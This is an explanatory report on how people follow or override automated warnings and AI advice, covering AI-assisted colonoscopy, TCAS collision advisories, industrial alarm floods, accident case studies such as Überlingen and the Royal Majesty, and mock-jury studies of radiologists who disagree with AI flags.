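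Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 procedures each. The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

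This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. All four centres adopted the system, so there was no centre without AI to show whether detection was falling anyway. The patients also differed between the two periods. The later period had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and this should have raised the detection rate. Other differences could have lowered it. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. It is also unclear whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were chosen at random.

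The fall was also limited to the main measure. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, and found cancer in eight patients after the change and six before it. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they are not evidence that doctors began to miss the most dangerous growths.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that skill loss could distort the results of trials of the AI. In 44 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. If doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working alone because they also used the AI, the eight-point difference would overstate the AI's benefit. Zhou thinks this is hard to establish without knowing which trials used the same doctors for both groups.

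Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to lose a skill. An earlier experiment found that people's eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking suspicious areas, and the Polish doctors may have kept this habit when they worked without AI. Practice without AI might restore a lost skill, but a doctor who has stopped searching the whole screen may need only a reminder. A hospital would have to track each doctor's detection rate on days without AI to tell a lost skill from a changed habit, and the Polish study had too few procedures per doctor to do this.

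## Records from cockpits and control rooms

Prescribing software logs whether a doctor changed or kept an order after an alert. A pilot responds to a resolution advisory by changing how fast the aircraft climbs or descends, which air traffic radar can track from the ground. Analysts then have to decide how large and how quick a change counts as following the advisory, and their results have differed greatly depending on that decision.

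### How TCAS arrives at an instruction

If two aircraft are four nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots, they will meet in 30 seconds. TCAS makes this kind of calculation continuously:

1. About once a second, it sends a signal to nearby aircraft. Their transponders reply with their altitude, and the delay before each reply gives the distance.
2. It estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest and how far apart they will then be. If they will pass far enough apart horizontally, it issues no resolution advisory.
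3. It usually gives a traffic alert first, which prepares the crew and helps them look for the other aircraft.
4. If the time falls below the limit for that altitude, it compares going up with going down. The FAA explains that it seeks a vertical distance of 300 to 700 feet with as little change of path as possible. If both directions would achieve this, it picks the one that avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude.
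5. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, it sends its choice to that unit, which picks the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at once, a fixed rule makes one of them reverse.
6. It keeps checking, and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the instruction if the other aircraft does something unexpected.

The timing of TCAS advisories depends on the pilot responding promptly. Londner and Moss (2017) report in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that the system allows 5 seconds for the pilot to start responding to the first advisory and 2.5 seconds for any later one. It also assumes that the pilot then changes vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute every second. A crew in level flight told to descend at 1,500 feet per minute would therefore reach that rate just over eight seconds after the first advisory.

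### Two ways to score the same response

In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) examined a year of radar data from busy European airspace for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. They counted 1,373 resolution advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or one every 6,567 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years. In the latest edition of the full study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) revised the count to 1,503, or about one every 6,000 hours.

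The first edition scored pilots' responses by one method. The researchers added a second after experts questioned whether the original method was fair to pilots. The table shows results from both for first advisories that lasted long enough to score.

| Response | Method A, after 8 seconds | Method B, after 8 seconds | Method A, after 12 seconds | Method B, after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
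| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% | 17% | 28% |
| No response | Not a separate category | 9% | Not a separate category | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% | 17% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% | 11% | 11% |

Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the advisory requires. Method B compares it with the vertical speed a pilot could have reached by then, given the aircraft's initial motion, a five-second reaction time and normal acceleration.

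Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS issues a climb advisory. A pilot who responds exactly as the system's design assumes will still be descending at about 550 feet per minute after eight seconds. Method A scores this response as opposite because the aircraft is still descending, while Method B scores it as following the advisory. If the pilot does nothing, Method A again scores the response as opposite, but Method B scores it as no response. Method B scores a response as opposite only if the pilot descends faster.

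The 34% is therefore not the share of pilots who chose to go the wrong way, nor is the 1% the share of aircraft still moving the wrong way. Michalski and Drozdowski think Method A may count too many opposite responses. Most of the opposite responses were to instructions to level off, which made up 65% of first advisories. In one case, the crew took more than 20 seconds to comply but still passed the other aircraft with 952 feet of vertical separation.

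The two methods give much closer results for instructions to climb or descend. By either method, crews followed at most about a third of these. Crews in level flight did especially badly. Of the 22 told to climb, 2 followed the advisory and 15 made no measurable response. One crew that did not respond to a climb advisory passed less than a nautical mile from the other aircraft and within 24 feet of its altitude.

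Radar also makes the timing less precise because it updates every few seconds, so a response scored at eight seconds may have come up to 11 seconds after the advisory. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the federations of pilots and controllers to their members, quoted the 38% and 34% from the first edition without any of these qualifications. Anyone who uses a compliance figure needs to know when the analyst measured the response, how large a response counted as compliance, and whether the score allowed for the aircraft's earlier movement.

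### American radar and pilots' own accounts

Londner and Moss used a more lenient test. They counted a response if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the advisories called for 1,500 feet per minute. By this test, crews responded in 56% of 80,955 encounters near large US airports between 2008 and 2016. An earlier US study had estimated compliance at 41% for climb advisories and 59% for descend advisories. The tests and the airspace differ, so these figures do not show whether American crews follow advisories more often than European crews.

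Response rates also varied widely by situation. Crews responded to 29% of advisories that reversed their direction of flight, which implies a response rate of about 71% for the rest. When they were approaching parallel runways and had to change from descending to climbing, they responded only 7% of the time. A crew that climbs there must abandon the landing, often while they can see the other aircraft.

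Londner and Moss then simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters. They estimated a higher collision risk when the chance of a crew responding varied with the situation than when they used the average chance for every climb or descend advisory. They predicted that crews would respond less often in the encounters where a response would help most. This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that crews in real danger behave like those in routine encounters with similar flight paths.

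Pilots give a more favourable account. The *TCAS RA Survey*, for which EUROCONTROL collected 3,800 voluntary responses from 90 countries, estimated that crews do not follow about 11% of advisories. This is close to the 10% that Method B scored as opposite or no response. Pilots who climbed too gently may have believed they had complied, which would explain much of the gap between the survey and the radar results. The 11% and 10% figures could also be close by coincidence, since pilots may forget or leave out their own failures.

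In the survey, the most common reason for not following an advisory, at 45%, was that the crew had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. The survey's analysts did not accept this reason as valid, but thought that about 38% of the deviations might be legitimate, for example because the aircraft was close to the ground or the advisory ended too soon. Sightings probably do not explain all the poor responses recorded on radar, because Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor responses at high altitude, where crews are less likely to see each other in time.

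Some pilots also misunderstood the instruction. An earlier version of TCAS II announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", and EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) reports that some pilots unintentionally did the opposite. The FAA explains that the next version used "Level off, level off" to make it clearer that pilots should reduce their vertical speed. A reader could not tell from the older system's logs whether a pilot had misunderstood the words or rejected the advice.

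### Advisories between safely separated aircraft

Crews may also hesitate because many advisories arise in normal traffic. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011), an MIT Lincoln Laboratory study, covers 36,689 advisories from five busy US areas. About 66% came from encounters with 500 feet of vertical separation and 7% from encounters with 1,000 feet, both standard distances in US airspace.

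Controllers can keep aircraft a smaller vertical distance apart when one of them is flying under visual rules. TCAS treats anything below 600 feet as too close, so these aircraft can set it off while flying as they should. Aircraft 1,000 feet apart can also set it off if one is about to level off from a fast climb or descent.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) calls an advisory "unnecessary" if there was no risk of collision. Many of these advisories would probably qualify, but only 15% of those issued at standard separation told the crew to climb or descend. Most of the others told them to reduce their vertical speed or not to change it. An instruction not to change vertical speed requires no action from a crew who weren't planning to change it, which makes it a nuisance alarm in the strict sense. It could still prevent a collision if they were about to climb.

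TCAS's designers included this warning because aircraft 500 feet apart have very little time to react if one suddenly moves towards the other. Olszta and Olson therefore warn against removing such advisories without studying the effect on safety. Following advisories can be sensible even if few of them involve real danger, because a needless change of altitude usually does far less harm than a collision.

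### What counts as too many alarms in a plant

Operators in process plants get alarms far more often than pilots get resolution advisories. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineering body, defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. By this definition, a message that a pump has started normally should not be an alarm. A standing alarm is one whose cause is still present, and it becomes stale if it stays active for a long time, such as 24 hours. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms reach an operator in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five arrive in ten minutes.

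The Safety Centre draws its targets from EEMUA 191, a guide for users of engineering equipment, and ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarm systems.

| Measure for one operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time in flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Stale alarms | Fewer than 5 (ISA-18.2) or 10 (EEMUA 191) | More than 20 |

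The first target gives an operator ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. It amounts to 144 alarms a day, fewer than the 187 audible alarms that each intensive-care bed produced in the San Francisco study.

A plant can meet the average target and still have more alarms in an emergency than its operator can handle. Suppose a plant has 44 alarms spread across the day and another 100 in a single ten-minute period. Its average is still one every ten minutes, and it spends only 0.7% of the day in flood, so only the peak rate reveals the problem. In the Louisiana tests, refinery operators needed 26 seconds per alarm at the highest rate. At that pace, an operator would take 43 minutes to work through those 100 alarms.

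The targets are easier to find than good evidence of how well plants meet them. The Safety Centre's guidance includes no survey of actual alarm rates. *Examination of Events That Occur during an Alarm Flood* (2015), a conference paper on process safety, describes floods as a significant problem at many plants, but its abstract gives no rates. It attributes the floods to modern control systems, in which adding an alarm takes much less work than deciding whether anyone needs it.

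### Why floods survive alarm rationalisation

Alarm rationalisation is a review of which alarms a plant needs and how urgent each one is. A team that includes operators and engineers removes or changes alarms that require no action, ranks the rest and records the reason for each. About 80% should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, so that high-priority alarms stand out. A plant can begin with the few alarms that repeat most often, which the Safety Centre calls "bad actors", or review the whole list.

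According to the conference paper, such reviews typically lower average alarm rates, but a large majority bring no real improvement in floods. This is because the team usually chooses settings for a plant in full operation. A low-flow alarm is useful while a pump is running, but it adds nothing once the operator knows the pump has stopped. If dozens of alarms have such settings, one stopped pump can set them all off. The review can even make floods worse. During a flood, a critical alarm may scroll off the screen before the operator reads it.

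The abstract gives no before-and-after figures, so it does not show how often this happens. But the explanation is plausible, because repeated alarms in steady operation and a burst of alarms after a fault have different causes. Fixing a faulty sensor that triggers an alarm every few minutes will lower the average alarm rate without changing the burst that follows when a pump stops.

One remedy is to make alarm settings depend on what the plant is doing, so that the low-flow alarm stays silent when its pump is off. The Safety Centre recommends advanced methods for plants that spend too long in alarm flood. Designers would have to test them carefully, because suppressing most alarms slowed operators down in at least one experiment.

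### Seconds in the cockpit, minutes in the control room

An aircraft receives one resolution advisory every 6,000 hours. In that time, a plant operator who gets one alarm every ten minutes would receive about 36,000. Operators therefore learn from experience which alarms rarely matter. This saves time, but it can mislead them when a familiar alarm has an unfamiliar cause.

Pilots get almost no such experience and depend on training. The pilot survey found that training covers less common advisories, such as those that require crossing the other aircraft's altitude, only around 30% of the time. It also found that pilots tend to respond better in flight if their training included unexpected advisories. An airline can make a simulator exercise more useful by not announcing when the advisory will come.

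A pilot receives a clear instruction from TCAS but has no time to investigate it. A plant operator often has time to check a second gauge, but the alarm may not indicate what to do. When a flood of alarms sounds at once, the operator loses that time and still has no instruction. Requiring operators to obey alarms as pilots obey TCAS would therefore do little good, but reducing alarm floods would give them time to use their judgement.

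### What the logs leave out

A radar record of an aircraft descending after an instruction to climb does not show why the pilot descended. The crew may have seen the other aircraft, misheard the instruction or reacted too slowly. They may also have obeyed a controller, as one crew did before the 2002 collision over Überlingen. The US recordings include neither controllers' instructions nor traffic alerts, so Londner and Moss could not tell these cases apart.

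Plant logs have a similar gap. When an operator silences an alarm by acknowledging it, the log records the time but not whether she read the message. If she didn't, counting acknowledgements would make her look attentive. Another operator may take no further action because she is already repairing the fault, and counting corrective actions could make her look careless.

Advisory logs also omit occasions when the system could not give an advisory. In two weeks of European radar data, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 airline flights, or 0.6%, on which TCAS appeared to be in a mode that gives traffic alerts but no resolution advisories. They believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. The display still shows nearby aircraft in this mode, so a crew might not notice the mistake and could take the absence of a resolution advisory as a sign of safety.

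To count cases of under-reliance, researchers would need to know both whether the advice was right and whether the crew followed it. Radar data show how close the aircraft came, but not how close they would have come if the crew had responded differently. Flight recorders would give more precise timings, and interviews soon after the event could establish what the crew saw and heard. Airlines regularly use flight data to check their crews' responses, but Drozdowski and Michalski report that airlines typically do not share the results.

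## Accidents in which an advisory was ignored or wrongly trusted

After a serious accident, investigators have voice recordings, interviews, manuals and training records as well as radar tracks and logs. They can often use these to work out what each person knew when they followed or overrode the advice.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft and was also guiding a late arrival from a second workstation. His colleague was resting, and managers had for years tolerated leaving one controller to work alone on quiet nights. Maintenance work had disabled his main telephone lines and the usual conflict warnings on his radar screen. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the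 danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone.

The table follows both cockpits, using BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | A pilot sees the other aircraft | |
| 50 | TCAS traffic alert | TCAS traffic alert |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly | |
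| 36 | The crew begin to descend; TCAS advisory to climb | TCAS advisory to descend, which the captain obeys |
| 33 | The copilot points out that TCAS says climb; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS advisory to descend faster |
| 13 | | The crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS advisory to climb faster; the copilot points it out again | |
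| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. Either the controller's instruction to the Tupolev or the one from TCAS could have kept the aircraft apart. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, presumably because the Boeing would have stayed level. The danger came from the Tupolev crew obeying the controller while the Boeing crew obeyed TCAS.

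The Tupolev's captain could not hear the Boeing's advisory, and BFU thinks he may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite instruction. One passage in his operations manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but others treated air traffic control as the main protection against collisions. The crew had studied TCAS in a classroom but had never practised with it in a simulator. BFU found it understandable that the captain thought his decision was correct. It believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend.

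Still, the copilot questioned the descent, so doubt was possible at the time. He had no official role on that flight, and the captain did not act on his objection. The captain most needed a general understanding of TCAS, which better manuals and training could have given him before the flight.

The BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization to require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever a controller says. It also asked for clearer rules and simulator training, and for advisories to be sent automatically to controllers, because the Zurich controller did not know that TCAS had contradicted him.

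Designers have since improved TCAS's ability to protect a crew that follows an advisory when the other crew does not. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) explains that version 7.0 could fail to reverse an advisory when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude. Both aircraft at Überlingen carried version 7 and were descending. Version 7.1 can detect that one crew is not complying and reverse the other crew's advisory, but only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four seconds remain before the aircraft are closest.

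### Crews with the other aircraft in sight

EUROCONTROL also describes seven less extreme events. In three of them, the crew followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS. One of these crews could see the other aircraft and descended faster, contrary to the advisory.

Other crews relied on what they saw or on their own reasoning. One did not respond to an advisory during an approach because they had misjudged an aircraft flying under visual rules. Another kept descending with such an aircraft in sight, and it then turned and descended towards them. A third ignored an instruction to descend because traffic was climbing from below, and they made the natural assumption that descending would increase the risk. However, the climbing aircraft may already be above by the time the two meet.

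A pilot who sees the other aircraft has her own evidence, but it is often weaker than it feels. She can tell little from it about what the other pilot will do next. According to the BFU, people can hardly judge another aircraft's distance or relative height at night and high altitude. The Tupolev and the Boeing were closing at about 710 knots, so their crews could not have recognised how near they were until the last few seconds.

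Some of the seven crews' decisions may still have been sound. In one event, a crew abandoning a landing close to terrain chose to keep a departing aircraft in sight instead of following the advisory, and the terrain may have justified that choice.

### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had more than a day to reconsider, compared with about half a minute for the Tupolev's captain. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the satellite antenna's cable came loose within an hour. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading without correcting for wind and current.

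The receiver chirped for one second and displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" in small type. It was in a chart room behind the officers' main console, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. The autopilot kept using the estimate as if it were a satellite position. About 33 hours later (24 according to Lee and See), the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

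The ship had drifted by only about half a mile an hour, and the officers' routine checks could not reveal the error because the coordinates they plotted by hand every hour came from the same GPS receiver. A loud alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from one that the autopilot calculated. Once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same speed and heading, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound. It had usually sounded during earlier GPS problems, so the officers had reason to rely on its silence.

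Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, offered better evidence and showed the correct position after the grounding. The chief officer said he had compared the two systems on his watch, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them. The chief officer also found a buoy on radar roughly where and when he expected one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming which buoy it was, but he told the master that the ship had passed the right one. The buoy on radar was probably a different one, which marked a wreck.

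On the following watch, the second officer could not find the next buoy. The GPS showed the ship on track, so he told the master he had seen it. Lookouts reported unexpected lights and later blue and white water ahead, but he took no action. The depth alarm was set to zero, the normal setting in harbour. At its usual setting at sea, it might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

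The second officer could have recognized that the display was wrong, because the missing buoy and the lights were independent evidence against it and he had time to check Loran-C. The chief officer's mistake is easier to understand, since the radar seemed to confirm what he already believed. The NTSB attributed the accident partly to over-reliance, but also to inadequate training and poor design.

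The NTSB called for alarms that continue until someone silences them, and for bridge systems that compare independent position receivers and alert the crew when their positions differ. With these alarms, an officer would learn of a lost signal without having to suspect it first. The NTSB also called for formal training and for watch officers to use more than one source of position.

### Milford Haven, 1994

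On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Liquid then built up in a vessel because its outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The operators had to deal with this false reading and a flood of alarms at the same time.

Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* reports that when the operators realised something was wrong, they tried to send the excess to the flare, where the refinery burned off unwanted gas. The flare system became overloaded and a corroded pipe gave way. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. It was a Sunday, and few people were at work. Rebuilding cost some £48 million.

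In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had divided the alarms equally, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm, while the refinery operators in the Louisiana tests needed at least 19.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists the excessive number of alarms among the causes. HSE also found that the control screens gave no adequate overview of the process. With an overview, the operators might have noticed that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving it, and so doubted the valve reading. Instead, they had to work this out from separate readings while the alarms kept coming.

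They had better grounds for shutting the unit down, because an operator can see that a plant is out of control without knowing which of 275 alarms matters most. HSE lists the attempts to keep the unit running as another cause. But a shutdown is expensive, and during hours of trouble each new problem may have looked fixable.

A summary by IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, recommends limiting alarms to the number an operator can monitor and documenting the response to each. It also recommends a formal hazard analysis of every plant change, because the refinery had modified equipment without assessing the consequences. High-level alarms in the flare system should prompt the removal of liquid before it overflows.

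Operators elsewhere have also stopped using alarms they could not keep up with. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident. The Energy Institute warns that in an emergency, even ten alarms a minute will make operators abandon the alarm list and look for another way to solve the problem.

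### The Patriot shootings, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects, classifies and shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter in separate incidents, killing three airmen, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. In another incident, a battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot attacked the battery's radar.

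The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to base. The Patriot system classified it as a radar-homing missile, so its crew believed they were the target. A British military inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and much of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived. The Patriot crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats and included little about false alarms.

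If failing to fire on a real missile would have killed about as many people as firing on a friendly aircraft, the crew should have fired only if the target was more likely than not a missile. They had no independent way to check the classification, so it is hard to say they should have known better.

Their commanders could have seen more reason for doubt. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile shot down, friendly aircraft could make up a substantial share of the system's targets even if it very rarely misclassified them. A crew looking at one track could not work out that share without knowing how often the system made such mistakes.

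The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Its full report is classified, but SpaceNews describes a public summary. The Board thought Patriot had too much autonomy and operators should have been more involved in choosing targets. It also criticised the methods for identifying friendly aircraft and the failure to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Board as saying that the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled nobody had fixed it.

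The Board wanted operators to have more say and BFU wanted pilots to have less, but these positions are compatible because the two systems had different information. TCAS had coordinated its advisories in a way that neither crew could see. A Patriot crew with data from other sensors might have recognised a friendly aircraft, but without those data, more authority would have done little to help a crew that had only one minute.

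### Hindsight and selection

Readers of an accident report know the outcome, and in experiments in the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know an outcome judge it more predictable than people who do not. The Royal Majesty's missed clues look obvious in a list, but on the bridge they came over several hours, mixed with readings that seemed normal. For judging whether someone could have known, an objection recorded at the time, like the Tupolev copilot's, is better evidence than a reader's impression afterwards.

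Accident reports can reveal causes that nobody had thought to test or count. The Boeing pilots had practised resolution advisories in a simulator, but their exercises did not include an advisory that conflicted with a controller's instruction. A log of pilots' responses would not include the fact that a controller was working alone with the telephone disconnected.

Accident reports cannot show how often the same conditions end harmlessly. The Energy Institute gives average peak rates of 180 to 350 alarms in ten minutes for several industries. The rate at Milford Haven, 275 alarms in 11 minutes, falls within that range, and most floods of that size presumably end without an explosion. A plant manager therefore cannot learn from the report on one explosion how much a flood of alarms raises the risk.

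EUROCONTROL's figures have the same problem. It examined 90 serious losses of separation between aircraft. In two of the seven most severe, a crew had not followed an advisory, and only luck prevented a collision. These cases are a good reason to study such decisions, but they don't show how risky it is to ignore an advisory. Calculating that risk requires knowing how often crews ignored advisories safely, and the sources EUROCONTROL consulted gave estimates from 1% to 35% for the share of advisories not followed.

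Overrides that prevent a disaster are the hardest to count. If an operator correctly ignores a false alarm, usually nothing happens and nobody investigates.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

In one well-known case, an officer was right to override a warning. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when he received a satellite warning that the United States had launched a missile, then warnings of four more. He had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

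In interviews years later, Petrov explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches either. These were reasons to doubt this particular warning, beyond a general distrust of machines. But radar might not yet have been able to detect real missiles, so the lack of confirmation was weaker evidence than the small number of launches.

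His success is a poor guide to how often people should override warnings. By his own account, he thought the chance of a real attack was about even, so he could easily have been wrong. People celebrate him because the alarm was false, but if there had been a small, real attack, the same reasoning would now look like a disastrous failure to believe the evidence. Most of what we know about his thinking also comes from his own recollections.

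The consequences of the two possible errors were also unusually unequal. Reporting a false attack as real might have helped to start a nuclear war. If he had dismissed a real attack, his superiors would have lost some warning time, but radar could still have detected the missiles before they landed. A 50% chance of an attack was therefore too low to justify reporting one as certain.

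## Mock-jury studies of blame for overriding AI

A doctor who wrongly overrides an advisory may harm her patient, who may then sue her. The threshold rule for acting on an alarm leaves out the lawsuit because, in medicine, the rule usually compares two possible harms to the patient.

Suppose an AI system flags a scan, but the radiologist sees nothing wrong and puts the chance of disease at 2%. A needless follow-up scan would do the patient C of harm, counting money, worry and discomfort, and missing the disease would do 20 C. A follow-up is worthwhile for the patient only if the chance of disease is above 1/21, or about 5%, so the radiologist should not order it. Now suppose she would also lose an average of 40 C in damages and reputation if she missed the disease, but nothing if she ordered a needless scan. If she weighs her own losses equally with the patient's, her threshold falls to 1/61,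 or about 1.6%, and she orders the scan.

Among 1,000 such patients, the scans would find disease in 20 and save them 400 C in total, but the other 980 would lose 980 C. The patients as a group would lose a net 580 C so that the radiologist could avoid blame, a practice doctors call defensive medicine.

The imbalance in the example is realistic in direction, if not in size. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 paper on the UK and Ireland, cites a review in which almost a third of medical claims over 11 years targeted radiology. Most of these alleged a missed or late diagnosis of a tumour. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 paper, cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists reported the fear of being sued as a source of stress.

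### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

In 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested whether an AI flag increases this blame. They asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other a lung cancer that later killed the patient. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. The table gives the results for the brain bleed.

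| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | About 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged the bleed, and half of its flags are false | 48.8% |

For the cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient's family when the AI had flagged it and 63.5% when the AI had missed it too.

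In the bleed case, when the AI flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed, the share of mock jurors who sided against the radiologist was about 17 percentage points higher than with no AI. When the AI also missed the bleed, the share was only about six points lower than with no AI, a difference that could be chance. Weighted by how often each outcome happens, these results imply that AI makes a missed bleed harder to defend on average if it flags more than about a quarter of the bleeds the radiologist ends up missing.

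Using the AI can still lower her total legal risk. Suppose she would miss ten bleeds without the AI, and the AI flags eight of them. If she accepts six of those flags and rejects two, she misses four bleeds instead of ten. If every patient sued and jurors decided as they did in the experiment, she would lose between two and three cases with the AI and between five and six without it. Jurors would penalize her for rejecting correct flags, but she would have far fewer misses to be sued over.

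Bernstein suggests that people think AI "gets everything perfect", and so sympathise more with the radiologist once they learn the AI's error rate. That fits the fall from 72.9% to 48.8%, but it does not explain why an error rate also helped the radiologist who had agreed with the AI. Perhaps seeing any figure for missed bleeds reminded participants that some are hard to see.

Some of the penalty may also be reasonable. If half of an AI's flags are true, a flag by itself implies a 50% chance of a bleed. With the costs in the earlier example, a radiologist who reads the scan as clear could dismiss the flag only if that reading were more than 20 times as likely without a bleed as with one. Suppose she recognises 90% of bleeds and wrongly reports one on 5% of normal scans. A clear reading is then only 9.5 times as likely without a bleed, which leaves about a 10% chance of a bleed, so she should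 investigate further. On these assumptions, she would have had reason to be careful even at the error rate that made jurors more lenient.

### How much pressure the flag adds

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports Bernstein's concern that doctors will respond to the penalty with more defensive medicine. Defensive medicine puts patients through extra tests and raises health costs for everyone. Grayson Baird, who worked on the experiment, argues that disagreeing with AI has become too risky for radiologists.

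The experiment suggests that the flag adds less to this pressure than the rise in verdicts from 56% to 73% implies. If the radiologist's expected loss rises in the same proportion, it goes from 40 C to 52 C in the example, and her threshold for ordering a scan falls only from 1.6% to 1.4%. Most of the pressure existed before the AI, because patients already sued over missed disease.

The AI may also add pressure by raising doubts about scans that the radiologist would otherwise have passed as normal. Its findings can also become evidence, since some institutions keep them permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. A patient who might never have sued could do so after learning that the software had marked the tumour.

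Fear of blame for overriding AI could sometimes improve decisions. The radiologists reading knee scans and the doctors using CORA rejected too much good advice, and pressure to follow it could have made them more accurate. But that pressure is the same whether the advice is right or wrong, so it would help patients only where the AI is right in most disagreements or where following a false flag does little harm.

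### Reading the scan twice

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and four colleagues then tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects blame. They gave 282 participants the case of a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist found no bleeding. The patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make a bleed much worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

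Some participants were told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of these 142 people (74.7%) decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The others were told that the radiologist had read the scan alone first and then again with the AI's result, and 74 of these 140 (52.9%) decided the same. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

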